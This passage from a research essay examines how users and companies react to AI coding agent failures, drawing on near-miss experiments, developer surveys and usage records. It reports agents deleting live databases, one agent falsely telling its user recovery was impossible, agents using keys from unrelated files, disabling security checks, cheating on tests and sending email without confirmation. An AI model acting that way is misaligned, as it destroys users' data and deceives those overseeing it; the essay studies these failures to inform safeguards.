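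Dillon calls these two interpretations "resilient" and "vulnerable" in *Close encounters*, Dillon's own account of the research. When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can conclude that the city is hard to hurt, or that only luck saved it. Dillon believes the interpretation changes how bad the consequences seem more than how likely the event seems.

Neither interpretation is always correct. Extending the Bayesian example about unreported failures can show when each one is justified. Suppose a user again believes, as firmly as if they had watched 10,000 sessions, that an agent runs a destructive command in one session in 10,000. They have never tested their backup and give it an even chance of working, but with very little confidence (a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 over the probability that it works). Then the agent deletes the live database, and the backup works.

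| How the user counts the event | Chance of a destructive command | Chance that the backup fails | Chance of permanent loss per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| As an error and a recovery | 2 in 10,001 | 1 in 3 | About 1 in 15,000 |
| As a recovery only | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 3 | About 1 in 30,000 |

A user who counts everything that happened should become about a third more worried, while one who credits the backup but records the session as a success will become about a third less worried.

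If the user had already known that the agent ran a destructive command in one session in 100, another such command would be no surprise, but the working backup would be new information. Their estimate of permanent loss should fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 297, so some relief is reasonable. But if the data survived only because a colleague happened to copy it that morning, the recovery is no evidence about what will happen next time. The estimated chance of permanent loss should then double, to about 1 in 10,000.

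Grigorev's accident at DataTalks.Club shows the difference between luck and a working safeguard. He had no reason to expect AWS to have a hidden copy of his data, but he now tests his own backup every night. If an agent deleted the database again and he restored it from that backup, he could reasonably credit his safeguards.

### Near misses with real money at stake

Not every experiment finds that near misses make people bolder. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) had 160 participants buy or sell insurance against losing on a spin of a wheel with 18 fields. One field cost an uninsured player 18 units of play money, worth €14.40, so a fair price for the insurance was one unit. A near-loss was a spin that stopped right next to the losing field. Participants played 18 rounds, and the experimenters paid them for one chosen at random.

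Near-losses had no significant effect on what participants would pay or accept for insurance when a random draw set the price. When participants traded with one another, buyers offered 0.256 units more after a near-loss, about 12% of the average bid across the experiment. Sellers also asked for slightly more, though this result was statistically weaker. So where near-losses had an effect, they made people more cautious.

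Heinrich and colleagues point out that the earlier studies relied on hypothetical scenarios. That is a fair criticism of much of that work, but Dillon and Tinsley tied some students' pay to their results. The insurance experiment could also have missed a small effect, because participants saw only two near-losses on average.

The wheel also differs from an agent because people could see its odds. Everyone could see all 18 fields and count the losing one, so a near-loss gave them no new information and could sensibly be ignored. Users can't see an agent's odds of failure in that way. When an agent deletes the wrong database, the user learns that it can make this error with these permissions on this system, which a sensible person would not ignore.

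Wu, van Dijk and colleagues (2017), in *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses*, also used a wheel, in experiments with 51 and 104 people. Near-losses made participants feel luckier. According to Heinrich and colleagues' summary, participants then bet more cautiously if the wheel had stopped just before the losing field and less cautiously if it had just passed it. Most agent near misses resemble a wheel that has already passed the losing field, because the user finds out when the danger is over. However, the effect of position weakened when participants did not watch the wheel slow down, so it may also be weaker for users who only read about an error in a log.

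### What a notice about a harmless error could contain

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so their results may not apply to agents. If they do, software makers could influence whether users treat a harmless error as a warning, because users often learn about such errors from messages in the software.

Consider two possible messages after the agent deletes the wrong database and the developer gets it back:

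- "Cleanup finished. One table restored from backup."
- "The agent deleted the live customer table, not the test copy. All 4,100 customer records survived because someone had made an unscheduled copy this morning. The agent's key can still delete live tables."

Both messages are accurate, but the shorter one describes a disaster that did not occur, and a busy developer might find it reassuring. The longer one explains what the agent did, what the business could have lost, why that loss did not happen, and that the same thing could happen again.

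Describing the possible loss is probably the most important part. Dillon argues that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act, and that those who have escaped harm before may need extra information about what could have happened. A message that the agent makes this error once in 10,000 sessions would help a developer calculate the risk, but it might do less to change their habits than a message saying how many customer records were at risk.

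If a log records only whether the agent finished each task, the session in which the agent deleted and restored the customer table counts as a success. To be useful as a warning about near misses, the log would need to include the command, its target and whatever prevented the damage. Similarly, if a reviewing model stops an agent from deleting a live table but nobody tells the developer, the developer won't know that the agent tried.

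Public incident reports have a similar problem when the victim recovers the data. Readers who learn only that Replit restored Lemkin's database from a backup might conclude that the platform is resilient. They have more reason to worry if they also learn that the agent had told Lemkin recovery was impossible, and that testing and live use shared one database. Grigorev's post-mortem is a good model because he explained that his recovery depended on a snapshot he had not known about. He also tightened his controls, while Lemkin, who also recovered his data, soon gave Replit's agent more work. Two cases cannot show whether they acted differently because they interpreted their escapes differently. The harm was also harder for Grigorev to overlook, since his platform was down for a day and he now pays more for AWS.

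More warnings might eventually lead users to ignore them all. In 1996, some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed them, and then faced Hurricane Fran. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, which found that the needless evacuation played only a minor role in these people's decisions about Fran. This offers limited reassurance, because a coding agent could produce more alerts in a day than a coastal town gets in a decade.

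People can also like an explanation without becoming more careful. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 people to compare a chatbot's apologies for biased, invented or factually wrong answers. They generally preferred apologies that explained the error to routine or sympathetic ones, although preferences varied with the situation and the person. The study measured which apologies people liked, not whether they became more cautious. A good explanation might make an error feel resolved while the permission that allowed it is still in place. After deleting PocketOS's data, Crane's agent explained itself by listing the rules it had broken, but this did not restrict the key's permissions.

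Researchers could test this directly with failure scenarios like those that Mittal and colleagues showed to agent users. An experimenter could vary whether the data in a scenario is lost, survives because of a tested backup, or survives by luck, then ask participants to choose an agent's permissions for the next job. The experimenter could also offer one of Mittal and colleagues' answers, "No, and I do not think this would happen in my work". If more people picked it after a lucky ending than after a loss, lucky escapes would also be encouraging them to think that such accidents wouldn't happen to them.

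### When people watch software make mistakes

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five studies, participants predicted real outcomes, such as how well business students would do or how many airline passengers would depart from different US states. They first saw an algorithm's forecasts, a person's, both or neither, and then chose which forecaster to rely on. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

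This is a kind of deterrence, but it does not necessarily lead to better decisions. People who abandoned the more accurate forecaster made worse predictions. An agent user who reacted the same way might go back to typing every command by hand, even for jobs where the agent makes fewer mistakes.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied a tool closer to current AI. They published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data from 577 American adults. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams from another person's written instructions. The researchers had arranged for it to fail at one, three or five of them. To keep participants paying attention, the researchers had them guess beforehand whether each attempt would succeed. Participants saw a summary of the results at the end.

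They could then use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for a successful diagram, but they had to say how much they would pay for each attempt. Whether they got to use it depended on a random price, so bidding more than they thought the attempt was worth could only cost them money. If the tool's record had been a perfect guide to their own chances, an attempt would have been worth the tool's success rate times 50 cents.

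| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Value of an attempt at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors made people rely on the tool less, as the researchers expected, but the effect was modest. Between the best and worst records, the value of an attempt fell by 44%, while the average bid fell by only 22%. Participants undervalued the good tool more than the bad one. Their low bids were not necessarily irrational, because they may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions, which they could not judge from the demonstrations.

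Anthis and colleagues also expected people to react more strongly when the tool failed at simple diagrams, since a tool that can't do easy things seems less predictable. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, among people who saw five easy-task errors, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid about nine cents less than those who followed AI more closely. This fits the prediction that failures deter newcomers more than established users, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and following AI news is not the same as using AI.

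The participants watched the tool fail at someone else's task, so they were onlookers, like people who read about PocketOS. But the participants also saw every success and knew exactly how often the tool had failed, information that readers of Crane's post did not have.

### What happens when AI becomes the normal choice

Algorithm aversion may weaken as people get used to algorithms. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, ran two studies with 1,199 people in total. In the first, 594 participants read about a college that was testing how it screened applicants. Either a human admissions officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 former students who never graduated. Some participants read that human officers were the conventional choice, and others read that algorithms were. In both cases, the text said the conventional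 choice had been in place for ten years, was widely used and was essential to the system.

Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about continuing to use whoever had made it. The scale ran from 1 to 6, with higher numbers for harsher judgments.

| Conventional choice | Algorithm made the mistake | Human made the mistake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
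| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

The bias against the algorithm shrank by more than half when the algorithm was the conventional choice. Most of the change came from harsher judgments of the human, whose rating rose by 0.37. People hardly became more forgiving of the algorithm, whose rating fell by 0.10. Across both studies, the effect was especially strong when participants recommended which option to use in the future. When algorithms were the convention, these recommendations were biased against the human who had made the mistake.

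Something similar could happen with coding agents. Once a team writes most of its software with them, a deleted database might still shock everyone, but going back to manual work could seem stranger and riskier than keeping them. Failures would then become normal without anyone thinking they were acceptable. This is speculative, because it extrapolates from a story about college admissions in a study that Tariq and colleagues did not preregister. But it matches one of Lemkin's reasons for returning to Replit within days, which was that other platforms would not be much better.

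### Why errors and escapes have opposite effects

The two sets of findings are compatible because people seem to respond to the result they can see. Participants in the diagram experiment knew a drawing was wrong because they had seen the sketch it should have matched. In the near-miss experiments, the mission succeeded or the hurricane turned away, so the close call was easy to count as a success. A developer who gets broken code from an agent is in the first situation. A developer whose agent fixes the code perfectly, but only after deleting a table that had to be restored from a backup, is closer to the second.

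The experiments also measured different behaviors. Bids for the diagram tool reflected whether people wanted to use it at all, while the hurricane experiments tested whether people would protect themselves. Someone using an agent makes both decisions and can be cautious in one but not the other. A user tired of correcting an agent's code may give it fewer tasks but still leave it with a key that can delete the live database, because nothing terrible has happened yet.

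This could make better agents harder to supervise. Suppose one agent makes an obvious mistake in one task in five, another does so in one task in 500, and both run a destructive command in one task in 10,000. The first agent's user is reminded almost every day to check its work. The second agent's user may go months without a reminder and gradually stop checking, although a destructive command is just as likely. If algorithm aversion carries over to agents, ordinary mistakes currently give users some protection against rare disasters, and improving an agent's everyday work without making it less destructive would remove that protection.

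This could happen under the conditions Anthropic has observed, in which failures have become less likely while the possible damage has grown. But nobody in these experiments used an agent for months, so the effect on supervision is still a prediction.

### How closely the laboratory resembles delegated work

The diagram tool failed at least 10% of the time, often enough for participants to notice within ten attempts. Destructive agent errors are probably too rare for participants to see one in any practical experiment, so researchers have to exaggerate the error rate or describe the error in writing. The description-experience gap suggests that either choice could change how people react.

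Caution was also unrealistically easy in these experiments. Participants who distrusted the diagram tool could bid nothing and keep their money, and those in the forecasting studies could choose the human forecaster with no extra work. A developer who stops using an agent has to write the code themselves, and an engineer at a company like Amazon may also miss a target for using AI. Participants also risked little, and only the experimenters' money, with cents at stake in the diagram experiment and up to €14.40 in the insurance one. A developer may be risking an employer's data or a customer's bookings.

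None of the experiments asked participants to decide how much an agent could do without approval. Willingness to pay for a diagram is a reasonable measure of reliance, but a person can rely heavily on an agent in a sandbox and very little on one with access to live data. The near-miss studies come closer because they measured precautions, but evacuating is a single conspicuous act, while a permission setting can stay in place for months without anyone thinking about it.

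Interviews with people who use AI in their daily lives suggest that errors matter less when the benefits are large. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), people who felt that AI had given them more control over their lives did not significantly change how they used it, even after consequential errors. One woman had to make a presentation herself after a chatbot said it would do it and failed. She told it she could not deal with it at that moment, but kept using it because it had earlier helped her recognize spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A medical student who got a made-up figure in investment advice said of the chatbot, "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

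These people mostly talked to chatbots, and their own accounts of why they continued may leave out other reasons. But unlike the laboratory participants, they would have lost help they valued if they had given up the tool.

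## Surveys: what agent users do after hearing of or living through a failure

In 2026, researchers asked several groups of users about agent failures they had heard of or experienced. Most were still using agents, partly because the researchers had recruited current users. People who use agents for their work also lose something they value if they give them up. In nearly all the studies, researchers questioned each person only once, so the results can show which attitudes and habits go together, but not which came first.

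### Developers who know about incidents

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited participants through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a paid survey platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and rushed responses. Half of the 203 used agents every day.

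The survey listed seven kinds of action that an agent may ask to take, including running destructive commands, reading secret files and changing production settings. Of the developers surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

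Of the 201 developers who answered, 147 had come across at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, such as agent-written code with passwords or keys left in it. Of those 147, 103 (70%) often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 20 (43%) of the 46 who reported no incident or concern.

Wu and colleagues summarize the gap as an odds ratio of 3.02, which is the odds of approving actions carelessly in one group divided by the odds in the other. Among developers who knew of an incident, 103 did so and 44 didn't, which gives odds of about 2.3. Among the others, 20 did and 26 didn't, which gives odds of about 0.8. In percentages, that is 70% against 43%, so the developers who knew of an incident were about 1.6 times as likely to approve actions carelessly, not three times. The odds ratio is imprecise because the smaller group had only 46 people, and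 its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.46 to 6.38.

People who use agents heavily probably hear about more incidents and also approve more actions without reading them. Wu and colleagues therefore adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, and for whether they were recruited through Prolific or the other channels. The odds ratio fell only to 2.76, so these differences explain little of the gap.

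Other explanations are possible. A developer who runs five sessions at once may see many more requests, and read each one less carefully, than another daily user who runs a single session. Wu and colleagues did not measure workload or the number of requests. Careless approvals could also come first and lead to incidents that the developer then knows about. Some developers may skim the requests because they watch the agent's output and interrupt it when necessary, as 57% said they did. Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can also be sensible.

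A survey could produce a result like this one even if news of failures made every developer more careful. Suppose there are 100 bold developers and 100 wary ones. Of the bold ones, 90% skim requests if they haven't heard of a failure and 80% if they have. For the wary ones, the figures are 40% and 30%. Bold developers follow the subject more closely, so 90 of them hear of a failure, compared with 30 of the wary ones.

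| | Heard of a failure | Had not heard |
|---|---|---|
| Bold developers who skim | 72 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| Wary developers who skim | 9 of 30 | 28 of 70 |
| All developers who skim | 81 of 120 (68%) | 37 of 80 (46%) |

Hearing of a failure made both groups more careful, but the people who had heard of one were more careless overall. A large effect would be harder to miss in the overall figures. If hearing of a failure had cut skimming by 40 percentage points in both groups, 38% of those who had heard would skim, against 46% of the rest. The survey is therefore better evidence against a strong deterrent effect than against a mild one.

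### Who gets the most freedom, and with what protection

Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently agents worked in each of 11 development activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. For testing, 53% of developers gave a 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, compared with only 2.1% for differences between activities. The remaining 70% includes measurement error and each developer's own views about which activities need watching. A warning about one dangerous kind of work may therefore do little unless it reaches the people who give agents a lot of freedom in general.

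Wu and colleagues tested whether developers who gave agents more autonomy in an activity were also more likely to use safeguards, such as restricted access or a log of the agent's actions. They found no significant link in any of the 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard. If users typically responded to failures by adding safeguards, those who granted more autonomy should also have had more of them. Higher autonomy did go with approving actions without close review, in 48 of 77 pairs.

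However, a survey of this size can miss weak associations. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about allowlists, in which developers approve particular commands in advance, so a carefully chosen allowlist would not have shown up as a safeguard.

Worrying about agents made little difference to developers' safeguards either. Of the developers surveyed, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands and 64% about excessive permissions. More concerned developers tended to have some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details from prompts, but Wu and colleagues tested 80 links between concern and safeguards and found none that were statistically significant. The 65 developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

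The developers' answers about the future sound more careful. Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy. Of the 175 who gave classifiable answers, two thirds wanted agents to work more reliably, but 59% wanted to be able to limit what agents touch, see what they do, or undo their mistakes. One developer would happily give an agent broad freedom if it were hard for the agent to cause "a large, silent failure".

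These developers treat safeguards as a condition for granting more autonomy, which is what repair would look like in advance. But they were prompted to name conditions. Of the 90 developers who named one thing they would fix or add to their agents, only 12% mentioned limits, compared with 32% when the question was about autonomy. The lack of a link between autonomy and safeguards also suggests that many people who already give agents a lot of freedom did not wait for better protection.

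### Living through a failure

Mittal and colleagues studied both hearing about an incident and experiencing one. They first used an AI model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, and found 4,367 in which an agent had acted against its user's expectations. They sorted the failures into 23 types, from flattering the user to bypassing a security control. The most common type, at 15% of reported cases, was an agent that kept running without making progress.

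They then gave 73 experienced users short scenarios based on the posts. Each person rated five types of failure, for 365 ratings in total. For each type, participants said whether it had happened to them and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious it was and how likely they would be to delegate again.

| Had the failure happened to them? | Ratings | Seriousness, compared with "yes" | Willingness to delegate again, compared with "yes" |
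|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 187 | – | – |
| No, but it seemed plausible | 114 | 0.60 higher | 0.87 lower |
| No, and it seemed implausible | 64 | 0.84 higher | 0.98 lower |

People who had been through a failure were less put off by it than people who had only imagined it, as the description-experience gap would predict. They also found most failures easier to notice. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users see a failure as less serious because they have practical ways of dealing with it. The failures people had experienced may also have been milder than the ones in the scenarios.

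But the study could only include people who still used agents. Suppose 100 people experience the same failure, and 80 rate its seriousness at 2 while 20 rate it at 5, for an average of 2.6. If those 20 give up agents, the average in a later survey will be 2.0, while people who have only imagined the failure still rate it 2.6 on average. That gap of 0.6 is as large as the one Mittal and colleagues found, although nobody changed their mind. Dropouts are unlikely to explain the whole result, because few people would abandon an agent for flattering them. They could matter more for failures such as lost data or leaked passwords.

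Bypassing a security control, such as by disabling a check to finish a job, was the clear exception. Participants rated the seriousness of such a failure at 4.24 and their willingness to delegate after it at 2.14, about 0.9 points lower than after the other types. The PocketOS deletion, in which the agent used a key it found in an unrelated file, was a similar failure.

However, only 5 of the 17 people who rated this type of failure, the strongest deterrent in the study, had experienced it. The other 12 had only imagined it. Crane, who lived through something similar, kept using agents.

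Users also have trouble remembering many failures. At the start of their study, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure. Participants named just 14 of the 23 failure types without help, but after they read the scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each type. A survey that simply asks whether an agent has ever failed is likely to undercount failures, and users can't learn much from a failure they forget.

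### What users change afterwards

Giving the agent new instructions was the most common longer-term remedy in the study, but the choice depended on the type of failure. When an agent had overstepped its authority, people more often proposed changing its permissions. When it had misreported its work or cheated on a test, they more often proposed checking the results themselves.

People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing permissions, while those who had lived through one tended to favour new instructions and manual checks. One participant whose agent had changed too much discarded all its changes, redid the fix by hand, wrote stricter limits into the instructions and began reviewing every change. This participant rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

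Changing permissions has no downside in a hypothetical scenario, but in practice it may slow down every later task. Instructions are quick to write, but an agent can ignore them. Manual checks reduce autonomy while they last, but they take effort. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers found at least half of the listed supervision activities, such as reviewing unfamiliar code, very or extremely demanding. Half of the developers sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

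Users can strongly want to approve an agent's actions even when it does its job well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. In one, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. One acknowledged asking OpenClaw to send the email but had still expected to review it first.

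Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent did more than one would have authorized, even though it made no mistake. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. They rated their trust at 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 for the rest. They were much less worried when the agent identified which version of an assignment to submit because they could check its answer before acting on it, even though a mistake could have hurt their grade. They also rated the email task less successful than the others, so quality may explain part of the difference in trust.

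None of the 20 students refused to use the agent again. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. However, these were only plans, which the students gave minutes after using a test account and invented documents. The students were also new to agents of this kind, and newcomers may react more strongly than established users.

The students' caution depended heavily on the task, whereas the type of activity made little difference to the developers' ratings. The studies are compatible because an activity such as testing can include both harmless and irreversible actions, while sending an email is a single action. Wu and colleagues also suggest that habit and convenience may shape what people do in practice, and that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project. A user who wants to approve every email but no file searches needs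 an agent with separate settings for the two.

### Companies that had incidents and kept expanding

Surveys of executives reach far more people, but technology vendors pay for most of them. SailPoint (2025), which sells software for controlling access to company systems, published an early one. Rubrik, which sells tools for undoing agents' mistakes, supported Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026). Sinch (2026) surveyed companies about the agents they use to communicate with customers, and it sells the infrastructure for that communication. TechInformed describes a survey by the research firm EMA for Cequence, a security vendor. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, covers a survey for IBM, which sells AI and consulting. Each sponsor benefits if executives conclude that agents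 are unavoidable and poorly controlled.

| Survey | Respondents | Incidents | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SailPoint, May 2025 | Security and IT professionals and executives | 80% said their agents had taken unintended actions, according to CFO Dive | 98% planned to expand their use within a year |
| Economist Enterprise, December 2025 to January 2026 | 804 senior managers at large companies running agents | 98% had had a disruptive incident involving an agent | 90% were deploying agents faster than security teams could evaluate or govern them |
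| Sinch, January to February 2026 | 2,527 senior decision-makers | 74% of those with a live customer agent had rolled one back or shut one down | 98% were increasing investment in AI communications |
| EMA for Cequence, 2026 | 202 IT and security decision-makers | 65% had seen an agent act outside its scope or access | 46% were scaling agents across departments |
| IBM, September 2026 | 3,221 executives in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | 80% said an AI incident had reached the board or senior leaders | 75% expected agents to have some decision-making autonomy by 2027 |

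At most 2% of the companies in SailPoint's survey did not plan to expand their use of agents. Even if all of those companies had experienced an unintended action, at least 95% of the companies with such an experience still planned to use agents more. Incidents therefore rarely stopped companies from planning to expand. But SailPoint published its results in May 2025, two months before Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data, so these plans cannot be a response to any of the well-known database deletions.

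A company can also expand its use of agents while becoming more cautious. For example, it might add ten agents to draft reports and take production access away from another. None of these figures distinguishes such companies from those that expanded without becoming more cautious.

The most important comparison would be between companies that had an incident and similar ones that didn't. Economist Enterprise could not make this comparison because only about 16 of its 804 respondents had avoided an incident. It also surveyed only companies with agents in operation, so it missed any that had given them up. Nine in ten respondents expected more incidents whatever safeguards they used. They may have come to accept incidents as normal, but people can also expect an incident without finding it acceptable.

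Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) found that some companies had rolled back or shut down a deployed agent because of a governance failure. Leaked personal data was the most common reason, at 31%, followed by invented answers or risk to the brand, at 21%. But a rollback could mean anything from briefly returning to an earlier version to scrapping the agent for good. Nine in ten of the companies surveyed were due to have a live agent by the end of the year.

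Rollbacks were more common, at 81%, among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch says that these companies have better monitoring and so notice more failures. Some may also have built better safeguards after an agent failed, which would be repair. The survey asked each company only once, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. Some of the increased investment that 98% of companies reported may also have gone to safeguards, since about three quarters reported investing in trust, security and compliance.

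EMA's survey may help explain why executives might not see a failure elsewhere as relevant to them. In it, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said that new agents received just the access their task required. Of the 65% who had seen an agent overstep, just over half described a near miss that they had caught before it did material harm. They may have caught some of these because their safeguards worked rather than by luck.

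IBM's survey comes closest to asking what companies did after an incident. Of the companies where an incident had reached senior leaders, 40% changed their AI governance policy in response, which is 32% of all the companies surveyed. The figure doesn't show whether the new policies gave agents less freedom. Nordqvist also points out that a company may have responded with training or software changes without changing its policy, and that the incidents included data exposure and security breaches as well as agent failures.

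### A survey that found companies pulling back

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked a similar question in July and August, and the answers became more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in July, 75% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents either let agents make some production changes based on automated tests alone or were building systems to allow it within a year. That share fell to 56% in August, while the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

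The companies had reason to doubt their tests. Among those that tested agents and other AI features before release, 61% had at least one that passed its tests and then caused a failure that affected customers in the previous 12 months. But most of those 12 months came before both surveys, so these failures alone don't explain a sudden change between July and August.

The timing of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's first pause fits the change, but VentureBeat's data do not show what caused it. The two surveys used separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members, and the August group had only 140 people, about 118 of them at organizations that used autonomous agents. The August group also included more people with the final say on buying AI than the July group. Plumb checked whether this explained the fall and found an even larger fall among those buyers, from 88% to 61%.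 The larger number of buyers therefore probably does not explain the overall fall, but the August buyers may have differed from the July ones in other ways.

Even if the change was real, few companies may have withdrawn permissions from their agents. The 56% in August consisted of 32% who already allowed some unreviewed changes, for agents or changes they considered low-risk, and 24% who were still working towards allowing them. The total can fall because companies drop their plans, even if no agent loses a permission it already has.

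## Usage records: how much autonomy users grant over time

Surveys depend on what users remember and are willing to admit, but the companies that make agents can see what users do. Their records show people granting agents more autonomy over time. Most of these companies profit when people use agents more, and they did not collect the data to study reactions to failures.

### Autonomy and experience

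In a February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic compared Claude Code users who had signed up since September 19, 2025, by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which removes all manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users used it in over 40%.

Growing trust is probably only part of the reason experienced users auto-approve more. Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may have wanted fewer prompts all along and taken a while to change the setting. The most experienced users also used it unusually often. Someone who signed up in late September and reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five sessions a day. If heavy users auto-approve more from the start, auto-approval would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

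The longest turns, or stretches of work without a stop, also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 by January 2026. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models alone do not seem to explain it. Anthropic suggests that heavy users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

Some of this trust may have been justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

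### What more interruptions mean

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Giving up permission prompts may also reduce oversight less than it appears to, because users approve 93% of them, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

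Watching an agent and interrupting it works well when the user can reverse a mistake, such as an edit to the wrong file. It does not help when the damage is done before anyone can react, as in the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 of them, and the most common reasons were to provide missing context or corrections (32%) and that Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more often just because they take on harder tasks. Their higher interruption rate is therefore evidence that they still pay attention, but weak evidence that they would catch a destructive command.

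The evidence from code review is less reassuring. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to open-source projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, during seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers commented on specific lines of code 22% less often in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

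Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably paying less attention. But the study did not measure code quality, and if the agents improved, reviewers would reasonably approve more changes and find less to comment on. The proposed changes did not get smaller, but that rules out only the simplest version of this explanation.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset, contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. Users interrupted agents in about 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Meanwhile, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote practically all the code that developers kept rose from under 20% in February to over 50%. These users were early adopters, though, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

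### Standing permissions

Settings show more directly what an agent may do when nobody is watching. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets an agent run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The paper also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

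A standing rule can be harmless if it covers only a command that lists files. But Anthropic reports that 5% have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one allowing an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because a script can do almost anything. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. Almost half of users had given the agent practically unrestricted use of the command line if the figures cover all users, and about a quarter had if they cover only those with a rule. Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing manual prompts with auto mode, so it had a reason to emphasize how loosely people manage permissions.

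Agents were also doing more work in which a mistake can damage a live system. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, the share devoted to operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Grigorev's accident happened during this kind of work. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run.

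### Longer and larger jobs

Records from OpenAI show similar growth among the heaviest users. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how long Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked for each person per day. Between April and June 2026, the 99th percentile rose by about 25% among business users and 50% among individuals. Among OpenAI's own staff, it rose by nearly 88%, to about 71 hours a day. The total can exceed 24 hours because it adds together the time of agents working simultaneously.

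More running time does not necessarily mean less supervision, since someone could run three agents and check all of them carefully. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on Claude Code use at companies that use Jellyfish's software, comes closer to measuring supervision. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted 94 minutes, and in 83% of turns in that longest group, the user was active for 30% of the time or less. Not all of this was unsupervised work, because one agent ran for over three hours while waiting for an automated process to finish.

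The companies' figures also vary with the definitions they use. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that more than 60% of Codex users run several tasks at once at some point in the day. Johnston and colleagues found that only about a third of users outside OpenAI did so at any point during a week in June. Growth in a consistently defined measure is therefore better evidence than a single percentage.

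### Setting the records against the failures

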